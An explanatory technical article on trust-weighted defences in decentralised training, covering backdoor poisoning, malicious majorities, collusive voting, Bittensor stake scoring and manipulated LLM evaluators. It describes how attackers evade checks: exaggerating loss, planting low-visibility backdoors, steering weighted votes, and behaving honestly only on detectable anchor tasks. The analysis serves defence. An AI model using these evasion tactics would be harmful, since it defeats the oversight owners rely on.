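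On one dataset, with 20 honest auditors and 1 to 19 malicious ones, attackers made an unfair model pass as fair in 97% of audits without a defence and in 3% with locked weights. These attackers changed their reports every round to cancel out the honest ones, which made their own reports inconsistent. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who report consistently can evade detectors based on history, but argue that such attackers could not adapt to the honest reports.

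An auditor's first report always gets full weight because there is no history to compare it with, so an attacker that could return under a new name each round would always keep full weight. Biswas and colleagues rule this out by admitting only approved auditors who know one another's identities.

Locked weights would be hard to transfer to model training because honest training updates change as the model learns, while an honest auditor draws its questions from a fixed set, so its reports should look alike from round to round. Judging each contribution separately is easier to adopt, and it is another reason to keep a trusted trainer's audit rate at or above v.

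### False reports of loss

Some selection rules let an attacker get more turns without attacking. Assumpcao and Villas' server, for instance, trains with the six of its nine candidates that report the highest losses, and it cannot directly check those reports.

An attacker with full reputation and an average loss trains in 50% of rounds. If it exaggerates its loss enough to be among the top six every time, it trains whenever the server draws it as a candidate, which is in 75% of rounds. Exaggerating an average loss can therefore raise its chance of training by a factor of at most 1.5, the ratio of the nine candidates to the six training places. Reputation still limits how often the server draws the attacker. Once its reputation had fallen to 0.07, exaggerating would raise its chance of training only from about 7% to 10%.

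That limit depends on the attacker losing reputation, which happens only when the server sees the combined model's loss rise too far. A backdoor barely affects the loss, so an attacker who planted one could keep its reputation and its extra turns.

If the server chose the six at random from the nine, clients would gain nothing by exaggerating, but the server would no longer be targeting the data that the model handles worst, which was its reason for asking. Measuring the loss on a public dataset would prevent lying, but that dataset may not resemble the clients' private data. Seddik and colleagues' scheme avoids the problem because the owner selects trainers only by weights that it maintains itself.

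## When adversaries hold most of the weight

In most of the earlier examples, malicious trainers made up at most half of the community. An open project has no guarantee of this, particularly if one attacker can register many names. Whether trust weights still work against a malicious majority depends on who decides that an update is poisoned. The majority only delays the scheme if the owner decides by repeating the work, but it controls the penalties if the participants decide by voting.

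### Verdicts from outside the group

Suppose that 90 of 100 trainers are malicious and always poison, with v = 0.1, d = 0.9, S = 0.2 and no false alarms. The malicious selection probability, p, starts at 90%. For it to fall to one half, the average malicious weight has to drop to a ninth of its starting value, which takes about ten penalties per trainer. The owner catches only one poisoned update in 11, so the attackers get about 11,000 turns first. By the smooth approximation, p falls below one half after about 15,400 steps. (The identity for 1/w, which errs in the other direction, gives 12,300.)

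With outright exclusion, p falls below one half after about 1,100 steps, and the last attacker is removed after about 1,600. If 50 of the 100 trainers were malicious, removing them all would take about 3,100 steps. The larger group of attackers is removed sooner because honest trainers take fewer turns, so more audits fall on attackers.

An owner that suspects a malicious majority can use its audits better by doing them all at the start. Excluding 81 attackers, enough to bring p below one half, takes about 115 audits at any audit rate. If the owner audits a tenth of the steps, about 820 poisoned updates enter the model in the meantime, compared with only about nine if it audits every step and finishes in about 115 steps. Auditing early works only against attackers that poison from their first turn.

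### Releasing the model too early

Seddik and colleagues calculate that when a malicious majority faces no audits from the owner and p stays at 90%, the backdoor is present 100% of the time, whether honest steps preserve or reset a half-built backdoor.

The figure is slightly rounded. With τ = 10 and π = 5, the attackers need 11 steps on average to make the backdoor work in the preserving case and 19 in the resetting case. Removing it takes six honest steps in a row, which happens about once in 1.1 million steps when only a tenth of the steps are honest. If the backdoor is removed, the attackers restore it within about three steps.

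With audits and penalties, the attackers' chance of success still tends to zero in the long run, but an owner has to release the model at a particular step. The longest experiment in the paper ran for 10,000 steps. After that many steps with S = 0.2, p would still be between 58% and 65%. With the fitted lifespans of τ = 2 and π = 27, the model is clean only if the last 28 steps were all honest, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion.

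The backdoor would be present less than half the time only after roughly 56,000 to 70,000 steps in the resetting case, or 167,000 to 209,000 in the preserving case. An owner who stopped training earlier would probably release a compromised model.

Excluding the attackers could save a run of 10,000 steps, because they would be gone after about 1,600 steps and a backdoor with π = 27 would fade soon afterwards. Only ten trainers would then remain, so each would do ten times its original share of the work.

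### A small honest minority and false alarms

A false-alarm rate that hardly matters in an evenly split community can do serious harm when only ten trainers are honest. With exclusion and u = 1%, an honest trainer has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrongly excluded each time it is scheduled. The ten honest trainers would complete about 10,000 steps in total before the owner excluded them all. The attackers would take another 1,000, so the owner would run out of trainers at around step 11,000. At u = 10%, this would happen at around step 2,000.

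With partial penalties, the floor under p found earlier takes a simple form when written as odds. The long-run odds that a step goes to a malicious trainer are

(f/(n − f)) · (u/d)

With 90 malicious trainers, the first factor is 9. At u = 10% and d = 0.9, the second is 1/9, so the odds are even and p levels off at one half. The following values of p use the smooth approximation with S = 0.2.

| Steps | u = 0 | u = 1% | u = 10% |
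|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 66% | 72% |
| 100,000 | 6% | 12% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 9% | 50% |

For p to settle below one half, the detection rate must be more than f/(n − f) times the false-alarm rate. This threshold is 1 when half of the trainers are malicious, 9 when 90 of 100 are, and 99 when 99 of 100 are. At u = 10%, more training would not help, because half of the steps would remain malicious and a backdoor with π = 27 would almost never fade. Raising a trainer's weight after each passed audit, as in the earlier recovery rule, would remove this floor too.

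### Verdicts by weighted vote

Suppose the trainers vote on which updates are honest, with votes weighted by trust. A malicious coalition votes as a bloc, honest trainers vote correctly, and each trainer on the losing side of a vote loses a fifth of its weight.

If the coalition starts with 55% of the weight, its odds are 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. It wins the first vote, and the honest trainers' weights fall to 0.8 of what they were, which raises the coalition's odds by a factor of 1.25. After ten rounds the odds are

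1.22 / 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11.4

and the coalition has about 92% of the weight. If it starts with 45%, it loses every vote and ends with about 8%.

One half is therefore a tipping point. A coalition that starts with 51% of the weight reaches 91% after ten rounds, almost as much as one that starts with 55%. A larger penalty fraction makes the winning side's share grow faster, whether that side is honest or malicious.

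Littlestone and Warmuth's forecaster can predict well even when 90% of its advisers are unreliable, because it receives the correct answer after each prediction. Reputation-weighted trainer selection instead uses the participants' vote to determine who was wrong.

The change is slower if the vote judges only the trainer who did the audited step, as it might in community training. Suppose 60 of 100 trainers are malicious, and a tenth of steps go to a vote. The coalition always clears its own members and flags honest trainers. After 10,000 steps with S = 0.2, p has risen from 60% to 84%. If the owner had checked those steps itself, with d = 0.9, p would have fallen to about 30%.

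Delegating the vote to a small random committee makes it harder to predict when adversaries will take control. If a coalition has 45% of the weight and the system draws five voters in proportion to weight, the coalition has a majority on the committee 41% of the time. If just one such committee cut every honest trainer's weight by a fifth, the coalition's share would rise to 50.6%.

These examples are relevant to Seddik and colleagues' suggestion that future versions replace the owner's checks with a consensus protocol. Exactly half of the trainers in their main experiment are malicious, so a weighted vote would begin with a tie, and the first successful penalty could decide which side wins.

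Some designs already impose penalties of this kind by vote. In *PolyLink* (2025), a blockchain-based platform for running language models, a committee of validators scores each model's quality. A validator whose score is too far from the median loses a fixed share of its deposit. If three of five committee members agree on a false score, that score is the median, and the two honest members can lose part of their deposits for disagreeing with it.

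### Comparing trainers with one another

The replication scheme of Gupta and Vaidya has the same limit, since it needs f to be less than n/2. If 60 of 100 workers are malicious, the owner can still detect false gradients by giving each data point to 61 workers. At least one of them is honest, so any false gradient will produce a disagreement. But identifying the malicious workers by majority vote would take 121 copies, and there are only 100 workers.

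If all 60 malicious workers return the same false gradient, the owner receives 60 copies of one answer and 40 of another. It would receive the same split if the 60 were honest and the 40 were colluding, so more computation by the same workers would not show which answer is correct. The owner can find out by computing the disputed gradient itself.

Filters that compare updates can even penalise honest workers instead of malicious ones. With the settings from Bouchiha and Blanc's tests, the M-Krum filter scores each of 20 updates by its distance to its 12 nearest neighbours and keeps the best 13. If 14 workers are malicious and send nearly identical updates, each of their updates has 13 neighbours at almost no distance, so all 14 score better than any honest update. The filter then keeps 13 malicious updates and rejects the other one along with all six honest updates.

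Its detection rate would be 7% and its false-alarm rate 100%. If each rejection reduced a worker's weight, weight would shift towards the attackers in every round. A median fails similarly, because once more than half of the values are malicious, the middle one lies within the attackers' range.

### Manipulated evaluators

The effect appears in a simulation in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026). Proof of Quality is a way of paying strangers who run language models for others. Because proving that a model ran correctly takes a lot of computation, small evaluator models score each answer from 0 to 10 instead, and the combined score determines the payment. The models being run are already trained, but the evaluators have the same role as trainers who vote on one another's updates.

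Tian and colleagues drew three evaluators from a pool of five for each answer. They compared a plain average of the scores with a median, a trimmed mean and an average weighted by trust. Without attackers, the median of all five scores tracked answer quality, measured by overlap with reference answers, more closely than the average did, with a correlation of 0.75 compared with 0.58. The median limited the influence of one honest evaluator that tended to give better answers lower scores, with a correlation of −0.49.

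The advantage disappeared when four of the five evaluators were malicious and coordinated. The table shows how much the average payment to the nodes running the models changed.

| Attack | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean | Trust-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering scores | −52.1% | −57.2% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Raising scores | +39.3% | +44.9% | +44.9% | +39.4% |
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −0.5% | −1.1% |

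The median did worse than the plain average against both coordinated attacks. With four malicious evaluators in a pool of five, every draw of three includes at least two. In the 60% of draws that include the honest evaluator, a plain average gives its score a third of the weight, but the median usually ignores it as an outlier. Random noise did little harm because the attackers did not push in the same direction. (The trimmed mean matches the median exactly because dropping the highest and lowest of three scores leaves the middle one.)

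The trust weights made almost no difference. After each answer, the system multiplied an evaluator's weight by

1 + λ · (0.5 − deviation)

where λ is a learning rate and the deviation is the distance from the combined score as a fraction of the ten-point scale. An evaluator thus lost weight only if it was more than five points away. Typical deviations without attackers were between one and two points, so weights tended to rise until they reached their upper limit. Tian and colleagues also point to a feedback loop, since the combined score that judges the evaluators is itself made from their scores.

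A stricter threshold would make the weights respond more, but with a malicious majority they would respond in the wrong direction. Agreement can be a poor guide to quality even without an attack. *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (2026) reports that, without calibration, agreement can be negatively related to reference measures of quality.

### A claim of robustness with 60% strategic clients

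In *A Reputation-Aware Defense Framework for Strategic Behaviors in Federated Learning*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim that their reputation system keeps working when up to 60% of clients "act strategically". At that level, they report 77.1% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, compared with 70.2% for an older trust-based method. This would seem to contradict the points above if the system works without any outside check.

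Strategic clients in this paper are self-interested participants who save effort. In the experiments, some did only 20% of their training steps and others skipped half the rounds. Some worked honestly for the first 30% of rounds and then became lazy, and groups of three to five coordinated their laziness. Cai and colleagues explicitly exclude clients who send random noise or train on mislabelled data.

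The system has no trusted data. The largest part of a client's score measures how closely its update's direction matches that of the sum of all updates in the round. If 40 honest clients each send an update of size 1 in the right direction and 60 lazy clients each send one of size 0.2 in the same direction, the sum has size 52 and points the right way, so it is a sound standard for judging everyone. If the 60 instead sent updates of size 1 in the opposite direction, the sum would have size 20 and point the wrong way. The attackers would then get perfect alignment scores, and the honest clients would get the worst possible ones.

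The result is compatible with a tipping point at one half, because the lazy majority was not trying to steer the model towards a goal of its own. Collusion detection would not protect against a coordinated majority either, because it looks for clusters of similar updates that deviate from the general trend, and such a majority would set that trend. The paper reports detecting 85% of colluding groups, but these groups had at most five members.

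The accuracy figure is also uncertain. The text gives 77.1% for 60% strategic clients, but the results table gives the same figure for 40%, so one of the two may be a mistake.

### Stake-weighted scoring in Bittensor

Bittensor is an open network in which participants earn a cryptocurrency, TAO, for AI work. Lidin and colleagues ran Gauntlet, their scoring system for collaborative training, on Bittensor. The network had 128 active subnets as of March 2026, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). Each subnet handles a particular kind of task and has up to 256 participants. In each subnet, miners do the work and validators score it.

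A validator's influence depends on its stake, the amount of TAO that it and its backers have deposited. According to Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* page, the network finds the highest score for each miner that is supported by validators who together hold at least a fraction κ of the stake, and cuts any higher score down to that level. Bittensor's *kappa* page gives the default as 0.5, a simple majority of stake.

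An example with two miners shows how the rule's effect changes when adversaries hold half the stake. One miner does good work, and the other belongs to a dishonest coalition. Honest validators give the good miner 0.9 and the coalition's miner 0.1, and the coalition's validators do the reverse. The network then pays the miners in proportion to their stake-weighted scores after the cut.

| Coalition's stake | κ | Bad miner's share of the miners' pay |
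|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.5 | 16% |
| 55% | 0.5 | 84% |
| 45% | 0.6 | 50% |

The rule protects an honest majority well. If it didn't cut excessive scores, a coalition with 45% of the stake would win 46% of the pay for its miner. With 55%, the coalition decides which scores count as excessive, so the rule cuts the honest validators' high scores for the good miner. Those validators can also lose part of their own reward for scoring above the consensus.

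Raising κ does not solve the problem. At κ = 0.6, the coalition needs 60% of the stake to inflate its own miner's score, but just over 40% is enough to block a high score for the good miner.

Stake also grows with rewards. In Bittensor's model, if honest participants' share of the rewards is smaller than their share of the stake, their stake share shrinks, eventually to nothing. This can happen even when they begin with a majority. In Bittensor's simulations, honest participants with 60% of the stake had to contribute 60% of the network's useful work to keep that share when validators scored consistently, and 73% when scores varied widely, because inflated scores were then harder to distinguish from ordinary disagreement.

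The protection depends on who owns the stake, and ownership has been very concentrated. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed records of 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake.

Part of this concentration comes from counting miners, who need little stake, along with validators. Among validators alone, the top 1% still held about 66% of the stake in the median subnet. The researchers work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI. Their data ends just before an upgrade that changed how the network values subnets. They expected this to affect concentration, so the figures may not describe Bittensor today.

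A few large holders may be honest, and their stake might even stop a crowd of small attackers from winning a majority. But the safety of the scores would then depend on a few wallets, whose owners could collude, sell their stake or lose control of it. Stake also differs from a trust weight because an attacker can buy it without any record of honest work. Rewards don't closely follow performance either. Lui and Sun found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between miners' trust scores and their rewards, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 between stake and rewards.

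One proposal is to ignore any stake above the 88th percentile of wallets, which raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. A large holder could get around this cap by spreading its stake over many wallets, so the cap would need some way to establish who owns which wallet. Without a cap, splitting a stake gains nothing because influence is proportional to the total.

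### A small amount of trusted work

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) studies the general problem in which only a fraction α of the data is genuine and an adversary may have chosen the rest. If α is one half or less, no method can guarantee a single correct answer. With α = 10%, for instance, the adversary could add nine false groups of data, each as plausible as the genuine one.

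For a range of problems, an algorithm can still produce a short list of answers that contains at least one good one. A small trusted sample can then be enough to choose from the list. This sample can be much smaller than the one needed to learn the answer from scratch, because the untrusted data has already narrowed down the possibilities.

A similar check is possible in trainer selection. Suppose the owner gives the same step to all 100 trainers, and the 90 malicious ones return up to nine different false updates. The owner repeats the step once, finds the group that matches its own result, and can exclude everyone else. This takes 100 steps of the trainers' computation, or 1% of a 10,000-step run, and one step of the owner's. However, members of a coalition who compare their assignments would notice that they had all received the same step, and could compute it honestly to avoid exclusion.

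A system can also mix trusted checks with votes if the checks carry heavier penalties. Suppose a weighted vote decides nine rounds in ten, and a malicious majority wins each one. In the tenth round, an outside check exposes every attacker. With S = 0.2, the nine lost votes reduce honest trainers' weights to 0.8⁹, or 13% of their earlier value. The outside check more than offsets this loss if it removes more than 87% of each attacker's weight. With the ordinary 20% penalty, the attackers would keep gaining relative weight.

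Tian and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for their evaluators, which is to include occasional anchor tasks with stronger supervision. If the organiser already knows how good an answer is, it can judge an evaluator without consulting the others. The evaluators must not be able to tell which tasks are anchors, or they could score those honestly and manipulate the rest.

The trusted work must also be able to reveal the attack. A small set of clean, correctly labelled images would expose a majority that was ruining the whole model, but it contains no triggers, so a backdoored model would pass. Repeating a training step avoids this problem because the owner does not need to know the trigger.
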